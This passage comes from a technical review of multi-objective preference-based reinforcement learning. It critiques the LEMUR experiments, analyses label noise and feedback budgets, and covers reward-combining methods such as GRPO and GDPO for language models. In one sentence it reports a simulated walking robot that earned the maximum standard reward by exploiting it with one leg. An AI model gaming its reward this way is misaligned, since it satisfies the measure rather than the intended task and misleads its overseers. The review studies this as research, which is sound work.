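| MO-MetaWorld | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

The ranges are standard deviations over the five runs. LEMUR has a clear advantage only on MO-Hopper, where its hypervolume is 62% higher and its policies are more evenly spread. On the other three tasks, the hypervolumes are within one standard deviation of each other, and Pb-MORL has the higher average on two. LEMUR has lower average sparsity on all four tasks, but outside MO-Hopper the runs vary too much for the difference to be reliable.

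FPbRL averaged a hypervolume of 2.90 million on MO-MetaWorld with a single policy, more than LEMUR achieved with six. FPbRL never learned to close the drawer, so hypervolume is a poor measure of success on that task.

On MO-Cheetah, LEMUR's six policies seem to behave very similarly. Their sparsity of about 3,000 means a typical gap of about 55 between neighbours, which is small compared with 7,000, the approximate side of a square whose area equals the set's hypervolume. This similarity fits the narrow range of trade-offs that the teacher profiles allow.

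Adikari and colleagues also measured how well a single policy can serve both teachers on MO-Cheetah, using a Gini rule that gives two thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 ± 412, compared with 3,313 ± 929 for Pb-MORL. This is LEMUR's best result for a shared robot, because the two teachers' returns come from the same run. The gap is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal hypervolumes, though the Gini score takes the best individual run while hypervolume uses each policy's average return, which may partly explain the difference.

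The Gini score is also a weak test of fairness on this task, because a higher score mostly means a faster robot. Whenever the robot runs forward, Ben's return is lower than Ana's, because he gives less weight to velocity. The rule then gives his return two thirds of the weight, which makes the score a fixed weighted sum of 47% velocity and 53% control cost.

### How accurate the reward models were

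If pooling conflicting labels caused Pb-MORL's lower returns, its reward model should be less accurate than LEMUR's. Adikari and colleagues tested this by comparing the learned rewards with the teachers' true rewards on three tasks. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the learned reward ranks individual steps in exactly the same order as the true reward and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. They also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares the rankings of whole runs.

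| Task | Steps: LEMUR | Steps: Pb-MORL | Steps: FPbRL | Runs: LEMUR | Runs: Pb-MORL | Runs: FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | **0.945** | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.856 | 0.343 | **0.933** |
| MO-Cheetah | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| MO-MetaWorld | **0.520** | 0.231 | 0.085 | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

On MO-Hopper, Pb-MORL's reward model was much less accurate and its policies were worse, which fits the explanation. On MO-Cheetah, the two reward models were about equally accurate, so contradictory labels cannot explain why Pb-MORL gave the teachers lower returns.

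Adikari and colleagues say that LEMUR's reward models have the greatest advantage where the teacher profiles conflict most, citing MO-Hopper and MO-MetaWorld. But MO-MetaWorld has the same profiles as MO-Cheetah, so the difference in advantage between those two tasks must come from something else, such as how hard the true rewards are to learn.

FPbRL ranked whole runs on MO-Hopper better than LEMUR did but still failed to learn the task. An accurate ranking of finished runs may give a policy too little guidance about individual steps, or the failure may have come from FPbRL's policy learner.

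### Stronger conflict and near-agreement

Adikari and colleagues next made Ana and Ben disagree more. On MO-Cheetah, they moved the profiles from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and then to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each change also alters the size of the returns, so they reported

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{oracle}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R$ is LEMUR's return for a teacher. A policy that moves at random scores 0, and the oracle scores 1. LEMUR scored above 0.9 for both teachers at all three levels.

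On MO-Hopper, LEMUR achieved 81–87% of the oracle's return with the usual profiles, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Ana and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for Ben. The researchers then increased the conflict by changing Ben's profile to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and LEMUR achieved 86–97%. When they instead gave the cheetah's teachers nearly identical preferences, LEMUR still came close to the oracle but learned slightly more slowly.

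These are good results for learning separate rewards. Each reward model sees only one teacher's labels, so disagreement with the other teacher shouldn't make those labels harder to learn, and apparently it didn't. But the researchers included no pooled or mean-reward method in these tests, so the results can't show whether separate models become more valuable as conflict grows, which a developer choosing between the methods would want to know.

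LEMUR also stayed close to the oracle with three and four teachers on MO-Cheetah, which shows that it can handle more reward models. But the task has only two reward components, velocity and effort, so each additional teacher is another mixture of the two and adds no new dimension to the trade-off.

### Why the mean-reward baseline should have learned

Adikari and colleagues take the flat curves of the mean-reward and pooled baselines as support for their view that aggregation degrades performance. Their own teacher profiles count against this reading, although they do not discuss the point. Write $v$ for velocity and $c$ for control cost. On MO-Cheetah, the mean of the two teachers' true rewards is

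$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6v+0.4c)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4v+0.6c)=0.5v+0.5c.$$

A LEMUR policy that weights the teachers equally has this same target. LEMUR starts with six evenly spaced sets of policy weights, so its two middle policies give velocity 48% and 52% of the total weight, on either side of the baseline's 50%. If policies like these can learn to run in LEMUR, the average itself cannot be stopping the baseline from learning.

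The argument fails even if the two learned rewards differ in scale. That difference could tilt the average towards Ana or Ben, but both teachers reward fast running, so any mixture of accurate reward models should produce a robot that runs.

The component tests provide more direct evidence. LEMUR did about as well as usual when random policy weights pushed all six policies towards the same compromise. Returns were also comparable when Adikari and colleagues trained all six policies on a single Gini rule chosen in advance. Both versions still learned with every policy committed to essentially one trade-off.

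The successful versions had a population of policies and a shared replay buffer, and the mean-reward baseline had neither. Removing the shared buffer hurt LEMUR more than any other change. The baseline's single policy had as many simulator steps as the six policies together, but all its experience came from its own behaviour. If it got stuck in a poor gait, no other policy could supply examples of a better one. LEMUR also transfers network parameters between neighbouring policies, so one policy's success can spread to others. Equal numbers of simulator steps also may not mean equal training, because LEMUR updates all six policies.

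These differences may not be the whole explanation, since a single policy can learn on MO-Cheetah. In a separate experiment, Adikari and colleagues trained one soft actor-critic policy on Ana's learned reward and another on Ben's. Even after they mixed some of one policy's parameters into the other, the mixed policy earned more than 2,300 for Ana. It is odd that a single policy can learn from either teacher's reward but not from their average. The baseline's settings may have been unsuitable or its implementation faulty, but the published results do not show the cause.

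### Pooled labels that may not conflict

The pooled baseline's failure is also hard to interpret. If the pooled data include the query weights for each label, Ana's and Ben's answers are compatible, and one vector reward model could fit them all. That model would learn from twice as many labels as each of LEMUR's separate models.

Adikari and colleagues describe the procedure inconsistently. In their account of the algorithm, each question has its own randomly drawn weights, which LEMUR stores with the answer. But in their account of the baselines, each teacher answers every question under fixed weights, "exactly as in LEMUR". The pooled labels should be compatible under either procedure, as long as the learner knows which weights apply to each label.

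Conflicting labels are unlikely to explain why the robot learns almost nothing with the pooled baseline. If that baseline ignores the weights, the labels conflict, which could make the robot's compromise less precise. But both teachers prefer the faster clip unless the extra effort is large, so a single reward model should still learn that running is good.

The same uncertainty affects Pb-MORL, the strongest competing method. The researchers describe two ways to adapt it to several teachers: pooling the labels or training a separate reward model for each teacher. They discuss the results as if they came from the pooled version, but the results are listed only under the method's general name. If Pb-MORL's labels kept their weights, as in the original method, the MO-Hopper results show that separate models can be more accurate even when the labels are compatible. Something other than contradiction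 would then have to explain the advantage, such as the difficulty of fitting one network to a wider range of weights.

### Fixed welfare rules

FPbRL's poor results probably owe a good deal to PPO, the policy learner it used on MO-Hopper and MO-Cheetah. PPO learned slowly on MO-Cheetah even with the teachers' true rewards. Adikari and colleagues kept it because they thought an off-policy learner would change the method's meaning, but their own Gini version of LEMUR used soft actor-critic, which is off-policy, and learned well. FPbRL's results are therefore weaker evidence against committing to a fixed rule before training, as it does with its Gini rule, than they first appear.

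*FairDICE* (2025) gives another reason not to blame the fixed rule. It learns from recorded data with known rewards and maximises Nash welfare, which multiplies the objectives' values. On a hopping task with speed, height and energy as objectives, it directly found a policy that maximised this welfare. The weighted-sum methods in the same test had to search for suitable weights, which becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. FairDICE isn't a direct alternative to LEMUR, because it doesn't have to learn rewards from comparisons. But it shows that a developer can choose a welfare rule in advance and train successfully on much the same trade-off as in MO-Hopper.

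### Averaging policies instead of rewards

A way to obtain a compromise with less computation would be to train one policy for Ana and one for Ben, then average the parameters of the two networks. Changing the proportions would give a range of policies without further training. Adikari and colleagues tried this on MO-Cheetah. They started both policies from the same initial parameters and trained each on one teacher's learned reward. The table gives the true returns of the mixtures, averaged over five runs.

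| Share of Ben's parameters | Ana's return | Ben's return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The even mixture earns about a third as much reward as the mixtures near either end. Ana and Ben rank all five policies in the same order, so a compromise between conflicting aims does not explain its low reward. Both original policies had presumably learned to run, but with networks that work differently, and averaging their parameters produced a network that performs poorly.

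The researchers point out that parameter averaging usually relies on models staying close together after fine-tuning from a common starting point. These two policies shared a starting point but learned everything separately. The result is a good reason not to average independently trained control policies, but it provides little evidence about averaging rewards, which gives a single policy one consistent target from the beginning.

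### An experiment that would isolate separate reward learning

A fair test would give every version six policies, a shared replay buffer and the same number of policy updates. It could then change one choice at a time:

| Version | Reward models | What the six policies maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, open trade-off | One per teacher | A different weighted sum for each policy |
| Separate rewards, fixed trade-off | One per teacher | The same equal-weight average |
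| Pooled reward | One for all labels | The pooled reward |

Comparing the pooled version with the fixed version of separate rewards would show what learning rewards separately contributes, and comparing the fixed and open versions would show the value of leaving the trade-off undecided. The teachers should answer according to their own preferences without query weights, since real people do not supply them. The learned rewards also need a common scale, because otherwise an equally weighted average may favour one teacher.

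The researchers should report both teachers' returns for every policy, so that readers can judge how well the set serves separate users and whether it contains a good shared compromise. They should also repeat the test with increasing conflict between the teachers. With profiles of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average target on MO-Cheetah is still (0.5, 0.5), but it is far from either teacher's profile. A policy set should then give each teacher a much higher return than a fixed average does. With the original profiles, all three versions might perform about equally well.

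## Wrong labels and smaller feedback budgets

The scripted teachers in LEMUR's main tests never gave a wrong answer, and each answered 3,900 questions on MO-Cheetah. Real people make mistakes and lose patience with answering questions. Both problems affect separate reward models more than a pooled one, because each separate model learns from only one teacher's labels.

### What random flips do to a reward model

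Suppose a teacher prefers clip 1 with probability $p$, and each of her answers has a chance $e$ of recording the opposite of what she meant. Clip 1 then wins with probability

$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e.$$

At a flip rate of 15%, $q = 0.7p + 0.15$. If $p$ is above one half, $q$ is too, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the two clips correctly. The same is true for any flip rate below 50%.

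The developer needs more labels to establish the right order, though. If the teacher prefers clip 1 60% of the time, the flips reduce its share of wins to 57%, and its lead over an even split falls from 10 percentage points to 7. The number of labels needed to tell a lead from chance is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so a close pair like this one needs $(10/7)^2$, or about two, times as many labels.

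Flips also change the size of the learned scores. The Bradley–Terry fit turns a win rate of $q$ into a score gap of $\log(q/(1-q))$, which gives these results at a flip rate of 15%:

| True score gap | Win rate without flips | Win rate with flips | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% | 1.73 |

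Small gaps between two clips' scores shrink to about 70% of their size, while a gap of 4 shrinks to 41%. The model doesn't allow for mistaken answers, so it can fit an unexpected answer only by moving the two scores closer together.

### How one noisy stream shifts the balance

With a single reward, shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, but with several rewards, shrinking one more than another can change the outcome. Suppose 15% of Ben's labels flip and none of Ana's do. A true score gap of 2 then counts as 2 in Ana's reward and about 1.2 in Ben's.

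In the earlier table of invented gaits, the robot should walk when the policy weights are 35% for Ana and 65% for Ben. If all Ben's scores shrink to 60% of their true size, those weights work like 47% for Ana and 53% for Ben, and the robot canters instead. Ben loses influence because his answers are less reliable, even though his preferences and the policy weights haven't changed.

Rescaling both rewards to the same spread does not restore the balance, because the flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. True gaps of 1 and 4 become 0.67 and 1.64, so a difference that should count four times as much as another counts only about 2.4 times as much, and rescaling does not change that ratio. Random errors in the fitted scores also widen their spread. If such errors account for half the variance of Ben's learned reward, then after rescaling, his real preferences have only 71%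 of the spread they should have. Rescaling also cannot supply the missing common unit for comparing Ana's gains with Ben's losses.

A better remedy is to model the flips by fitting $(1-2e)p + e$ to the labels instead of $p$. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. With several teachers, the developer needs a separate estimate of $e$ for each, and can get it by asking each teacher about some obvious pairs twice. At a flip rate of 15%, a teacher's two answers about an obvious pair disagree about 26% of the time.

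Limiting the range of the rewards is a cruder approach. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use a function that keeps the learned reward for each step between −1 and 1, and they note that its scale therefore differs from the true reward's. This difference did no harm in their tests, which had only one reward, but two rewards with the same limits can still have very different spreads.

### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

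LEMUR's noise test also comes from B-Pref, a benchmark with two locomotion tasks, two robot-arm tasks and six kinds of scripted teacher. One teacher is perfect, and each of the others has a single flaw. The "Mistake" teacher flips 10% of its answers, and another chooses between clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Of the other three, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour, one calls close pairs equal, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip.

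Lee and colleagues used these teachers to test both PEBBLE, from which LEMUR takes its exploration phase and rescoring, and a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both methods learned fairly well from teachers whose labels were correct, including those that skipped pairs or declared ties. But they often did poorly with the teacher that wavered and the one that flipped 10% of its answers. Label smoothing, a common defence against wrong labels, did not help, and the formula for flips suggests why. Smoothing might replace a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, which changes the average label exactly as a 5% flip rate would and so shrinks the score gaps further.

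LEMUR appears to be less affected by wrong labels than Pb-MORL. Adikari and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the labels in every teacher's stream on MO-Cheetah and report that LEMUR still performed reasonably well, while Pb-MORL's returns fell more. They published these results only as graphs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

LEMUR's large feedback budget probably explains much of this. Its scripted teachers always choose the clip with the higher weighted total, so a well-chosen question can yield up to one bit of information. When 15% of the labels are flipped, the maximum falls to 0.39 bits. Therefore, 3,900 noisy labels carry about as much information as 1,500 clean ones, and LEMUR can learn adequate policies from 260 clean labels. Combining 15% flips with 260 labels would be a harder test, but the researchers varied noise and budget separately.

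The comparison with Pb-MORL also leaves the cause open. If Pb-MORL pooled the two streams, its reward model had twice as many labels, so random flips should have cancelled out more and made it more robust. Contradictory labels could outweigh that advantage, because fewer flips can reverse the result when a clip wins only narrowly in the pooled data. It is unclear whether the pooled labels did contradict each other, and there are no measurements of reward accuracy under noise to settle the question.

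Because both streams had the same flip rate, both rewards should have shrunk by similar amounts. The test therefore doesn't measure how far one unreliable teacher would shift the balance between the two rewards.

### Errors that fall on particular pairs

Random label flips are a mild form of error because most labels remain correct on every kind of pair. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied errors that depend on the clips. Some of their scripted teachers erred mostly on clips that looked alike, and others on clips that differed greatly in torque. In another version, they reversed the labels only on the pairs where the reward model was least certain.

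They mainly tested *RIME* (2024), a method designed to remove wrong labels. It trusts labels that agree with the reward model's own predictions and reverses some of those that strongly disagree. The table shows its average return on a single-objective cheetah task, over five runs:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Errors at random | Errors where the model is least certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 |
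| 20% | 555 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 |

The total number of errors is the same in each row, but in the last column they are concentrated in one group, where every label is wrong. For those pairs, $e = 1$ and the formula gives $q = 1-p$. The reward model learns the reverse of the teacher's preference, and more labels of the same kind only make it more confident. An exception was a walking task, where errors on uncertain pairs did less harm than random errors at rates of 10% to 30%.

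Errors on similar-looking clips often did less harm, which Li and colleagues attribute to similar clips having similar rewards. They also used vision-language models, which can interpret images, as teachers. The smallest model got 46% of the questions about balancing a pole on a cart wrong. The policy trained on its answers still earned −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors were random, because most of the model's mistakes were about similar images. But a larger model with 7% errors led to a worse policy than random errors did, at −158 against −22. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so this reversal may be due to chance.

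Li and colleagues also emphasise that RIME often lost to methods with no defence against noise. It missed first place in 94% of the conditions on the cheetah task, 63% on the walking task and 56% on a task with a four-legged robot. Because the comparison included four methods, one no better than the others would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME therefore did badly on the cheetah task but somewhat better than average on the other two.

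Cleaning labels in this way is risky when the data come from people who disagree. If Ana supplies 70% of a pooled dataset and Ben 30%, the pooled model will mostly predict Ana's choices. Ben's honest answers on contested pairs will then look wrong, and a method like RIME may reverse them. Keeping each person's data separate removes this danger, which is a good reason to do so even if the developer later averages the rewards.

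Labels filed under the wrong teacher, as in the earlier example of a shared login, make the two learned rewards more alike. If 15% of the labels in each stream belong to the other teacher, Ana's learned reward becomes roughly 85% hers and 15% Ben's, and Ben's becomes roughly 85% his and 15% Ana's. A policy trained entirely on Ana's learned reward then gives Ben's preferences 15% of the weight, and the range of trade-offs the developer can offer shrinks by about 30%. Rescaling cannot undo this, because the mixing has changed the direction of each reward. Filtering might help, since misfiled labels are a minority within each stream.

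Filtering is less likely to catch a systematic bias. If Ben judges effort by how fast the legs move, he will always mark down quick, light steps, even when they use little energy. Asking him again gives the same answer, and his reward model learns to penalise fast legs. Separate streams confine the mistake to Ben's reward, so it has little effect on policies that give that reward little weight. Adikari and colleagues did not test biased teachers, misfiled labels or noise in only one stream.

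### How many comparisons each teacher needs

Adikari and colleagues varied the budget on MO-Cheetah from 260 to 5,200 comparisons per teacher. Larger budgets led to faster learning and better policies. The researchers judge 260 comparisons enough for adequate policies on both objectives, but they don't define "adequate", and they again published only curves.

At four seconds per answer, 260 comparisons take about 17 minutes and the default 3,900 take more than four hours. Few volunteers would answer 3,900 questions about a running robot, so the result for 260 matters most in practice. But that result comes from an easy case in which the task has two simple reward components, the teachers make no mistakes, and the learner knows the exact weights behind every answer.

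Experiments with a single reward suggest that small budgets can be enough for simple behaviour. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, teaching a simulated hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also used 200 comparisons to correct a walking robot that had earned the maximum score on the standard reward by using only one leg.

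The length of the clips also affects how useful each answer is. With 300 comparisons per teacher, Adikari and colleagues tried clips of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. Returns rose faster at first with the shorter clips but levelled off by about 200,000 simulator steps, while returns with 50-step clips kept rising and overtook them. Lee and colleagues had also found that longer clips worked better than single steps on a four-legged robot. Longer clips cover more behaviour, since 300 pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps and 300 pairs of single steps contain only 600. The advantage would probably be larger with human teachers, because a scripted teacher can compare two single steps exactly, while a person would see two nearly still images.

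### Dividing a fixed total

All these budgets are per teacher. Two teachers answer 520 comparisons in total at 260 each, and 7,800 at the default of 3,900 each. LEMUR stayed close to its oracle with three and four teachers, though this again comes from plotted curves without exact values. The researchers do not report holding the total number of labels constant as they added teachers. If each teacher kept the default budget, four teachers answered 15,600 comparisons.

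A developer who can afford only a fixed number of labels faces a harder choice, because each added objective leaves fewer labels for the others. An even split of 1,000 labels is 500 each for two teachers, 250 each for four and 125 each for eight. Both 250 and 125 are below the smallest budget that Adikari and colleagues tried with scripted teachers.

A rough calculation shows when sharing or pooling is better than training separate models. Suppose each reward is linear with 20 features and most choices are close. The average squared error in a predicted score gap is then about four times the number of learned weights, divided by the total number of labels. With 1000 labels, eight separate models have 160 weights and an error of $4 \times 160/1000 = 0.64$. If all the teachers' rewards are mixtures of the same two components, as on MO-Cheetah, a model that shares those components has only 52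 free weights. A pooled model has 20, but its error also includes $D^2$, where $D$ is the typical distance between a teacher's true score gap and the average teacher's.

| Teachers | Labels each | Error, separate models | Error, two shared components | Error, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 + $D^2$ |
| 4 | 250 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 + $D^2$ |
| 8 | 125 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.08 + $D^2$ |

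Pooling beats separate models if $D$ is below 0.28 with two teachers, 0.49 with four and 0.75 with eight. For a pair on which the average teacher has no preference, a $D$ of 0.75 means a typical teacher picks one of the clips 68% of the time. So with eight teachers and 1,000 labels, the pooled model can be more accurate for the typical teacher even when the teachers visibly disagree, although it may still be less accurate for those with the most unusual preferences. When teachers prefer opposite clips and each picks their preferred one 88% of the time, $D$ is 2 on those pairs, and separate models beat pooling even with only 125 labels per teacher.

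Sharing components is the best of the three options with eight teachers unless $D$ is below about 0.36. It offers no gain with two teachers, because two separate rewards already have only two components. Flipping 15% of the labels roughly doubles every error in the table except $D^2$, so sharing and pooling become more attractive.

LEMUR's fully separate reward models therefore use labels inefficiently when there are many teachers and few labels. Neural networks do not follow the linear calculation exactly, but a test comparing all three designs at two, four and eight objectives, with a fixed total number of labels, would show which design works best for them in each case.

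### Choosing which questions to ask

A developer can also try to get more from each label by choosing which pairs to ask about. LEMUR picks pairs at random. Adikari and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and asked about those for which the reward model's prediction was least certain. This gave a consistent but small improvement on MO-Cheetah. Lee and colleagues had earlier seen no extra gain from such methods on their cheetah and walking tasks, but a clear gain on the more complex four-legged robot.

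The B-Pref experiments on the four-legged robot also support asking about uncertain pairs. With 2,000 questions, choosing uncertain pairs drew more "equally good" answers from the teacher who could declare ties, yet led to higher returns than choosing pairs at random. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random selection.

Scripted teachers can make this approach look better than it is, because they can judge a close pair perfectly. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that people's answers are unreliable when two options are nearly identical or entirely different. Their method accounts for this when it constructs a question. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips whose motions are easy to tell apart, and its researchers report faster learning on six simulated and four real robot tasks.

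Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer about an evenly matched pair carries 0.25 units of statistical information about the score gap, and an answer about a pair with a gap of 2 carries 0.105. If the teacher's answers on evenly matched pairs flip 40% of the time, the first figure drops to 0.01. A question about an evenly matched pair, which seems most useful based on the reward model's scores, is then about a tenth as informative as one about the easier pair.

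Newer methods estimate uncertainty with less computation or use it more selectively. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that tracks its uncertainty along a few directions in parameter space and updates it after every answer. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner requests feedback from its trainers only on the actions it was least certain about in the latest episode.

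Results for language models are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports significantly stronger reward models and fine-tuned models from actively chosen pairs than from pairs chosen by fixed rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection at equal budgets and finds that random selection is hard to beat. A modern language model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair may be informative enough.

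With several teachers, the developer must also decide how many questions to ask each one. LEMUR gives each teacher the same number in every round, which makes sense if they are equally reliable. Suppose the developer can ask 1,000 questions in total, and 15% of Ben's answers are flipped but none of Ana's are. Learning both rewards equally well, at least on close pairs, takes about 330 questions for Ana and 670 for Ben. Asking Ana about 410 and Ben about 590 minimizes the combined squared error, but leaves Ben with the less accurate reward model.

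## Language models: separate rewards, fixed weights and methods without reward models

Developers of language models usually separate feedback by criterion and seldom by person. For example, the same annotators might make one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for safety. The conflict is between two goals that most people share, unlike the conflict between Ana and Ben, who want different things.

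### Earlier methods and when they fix the trade-off

*Safe RLHF* (2023) fits one model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm. The developer sets a fixed limit on average harm before training. During training, the weight of the penalty on harm rises while the policy exceeds that limit and falls while the policy is below it.

*Fine-Grained RLHF* (2023) trains separate reward models for different kinds of error, such as irrelevant text and false statements, and adds their scores using weights chosen before the policy trains. *ArmoRM* (2024) predicts scores for many criteria and trains a small network to choose the weights for each prompt, so a maths question and a request for advice can get different weights. These weights are also fixed before any policy trains on the reward.

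*Rewarded Soups* (2023) fine-tunes one policy for each reward, then averages the policies' parameters in proportions the developer can choose after training. This relies on the policies staying close to their common starting point, unlike the control policies that Adikari and colleagues averaged. *MODPO* (2024) trains the policy directly on comparisons for one objective and uses reward models for the others as a correction. It needs a separate training run for each set of weights.

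### Does the combining rule matter?

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) is the most direct test of whether the rule for combining separate rewards matters. Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of responses on each of 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and trained a separate preference model for each. He then combined the models' scores using each of seven rules, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the Nash product.

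Williams tested how well six of the seven rules predicted human choices in a public dataset. All six did better than a single preference model and about as well as each other. Williams also trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with each rule and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the resulting policies. All of them were much better than one trained on a single preference model, while the differences between rules were "indistinguishable from noise".

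This is stronger evidence for using separate rewards than for treating the choice of rule as unimportant. Some of the principles correlated strongly, and almost any sensible rule would rank a response higher if it were better on 11 of 12 principles. In the earlier example, the choice among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) depended on the rule because each gain for one person was a loss for the other. Williams also compared the trained policies for only one small model, which may be too weak to show subtle differences.

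Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, report a case where the rule for combining rewards did matter. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer science questions, with one reward for a correct answer and one for the required format. On a hard set of graduate-level questions, adding the rewards and multiplying them both gave 27.9% accuracy, but 77% of answers had the right format with the sum, compared with 38% with the product. The product gives no reward for the right format when the answer is wrong, so on hard questions the policy is rarely rewarded for format. When the two rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the sum and the product gave nearly identical results.

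Separate models also let a developer see what annotators reward. When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which indicates that people preferred the more sycophantic responses. A developer could set that weight to zero or reverse it without collecting new feedback. This slightly lowers agreement with the human labels, as intended if the annotators rewarded flattery.

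### Adding rewards in current training

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing responses within the group saves memory by replacing the learned critic that PPO needs.

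According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), multiple rewards are usually added up and treated as a single reward. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek says in its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 that it added the reward for correct answers to a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly lower performance in return for more readable reasoning.

Adding the rewards first can hide which objective a response achieved. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem. Each answer earns one point if it is correct and one if it is short. The GDPO column below uses the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose.

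| Response | Correct | Short | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | **0.73** |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the long correct answer and the two short wrong ones the same positive advantage. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. One answer in four is correct, so the normalised correctness reward is 1.73 for response 1 and −0.58 for the others. Half the answers are short, so the normalised length reward is 1 for short answers and −1 for long ones. Response 1 therefore gets $1.73-1=0.73$, and responses 2 and 3 get $-0.58+1=0.42$. A final step rescales the advantages across all the prompts in the batch, so that their overall size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

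GRPO also loses the size of the differences between summed rewards. In a group of two responses, sums of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as sums of 0 and 2, although the second group contains a response that achieved both objectives. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a variant that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation. This variant preserves the size of the differences, but responses 1, 2 and 3 in the table would still tie.

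### What GDPO gains, and what it favours

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GDPO did better than GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3% for one with 4 billion, while keeping more responses within the length limit. The tool-calling task had a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. The variant without division matched GDPO's correctness score but failed to converge on the format reward.

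Part of that gain may come from a change in weights. In the raw sum, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. GDPO removes this difference in scale, which gives format more weight. A GRPO run with a higher weight on format would show how much of the improvement comes from breaking ties and how much from the change in weights.

Other groups found smaller benefits when they used GDPO as a baseline. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared it with GRPO on tool calling. GDPO was more accurate with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter model (35.6% against 36.3%). Liang and colleagues found that GDPO beat plain summing by 3.5 points on science questions with one model and scored within a point of it with two others. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had less reason to tune GDPO carefully,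 but the results suggest that its advantage depends on the task and the model.

GDPO also does not account for which objective matters more. The correct answer ranks first in the table only because fewer answers there are correct than short. If two answers were long and correct, one was short and wrong, and the fourth was neither short nor correct, the short wrong answer would get an advantage of 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42. If as many answers were correct as were short, an answer with only one of the two qualities would get the same advantage whichever it had.

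After normalisation, the gap between success and failure on a yes-or-no reward is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the group that succeeds. The gap is 2 when half the group succeeds and 4.1 when 15 responses out of 16 do. A single failure on an objective that the policy has nearly mastered can therefore dominate the update for a prompt. Continuous rewards have a similar problem. In an example from He and colleagues, differences of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become 1.41 after normalisation, almost as large as the 1.73 for real success on a harder objective, and the ranking of two responses reverses.

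Their remedy, SAW, weights each objective in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, measured over the current batch. Adding it to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward as a share of its maximum range and $\gamma$ controls how strongly a high $s$ reduces the weight. For example, if $\gamma=1$, the starting weights are equal, and $s$ is 90% for format and 30% for correctness, then correctness gets seven times the weight of format. In their mathematics tests, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though they trained each version only once.

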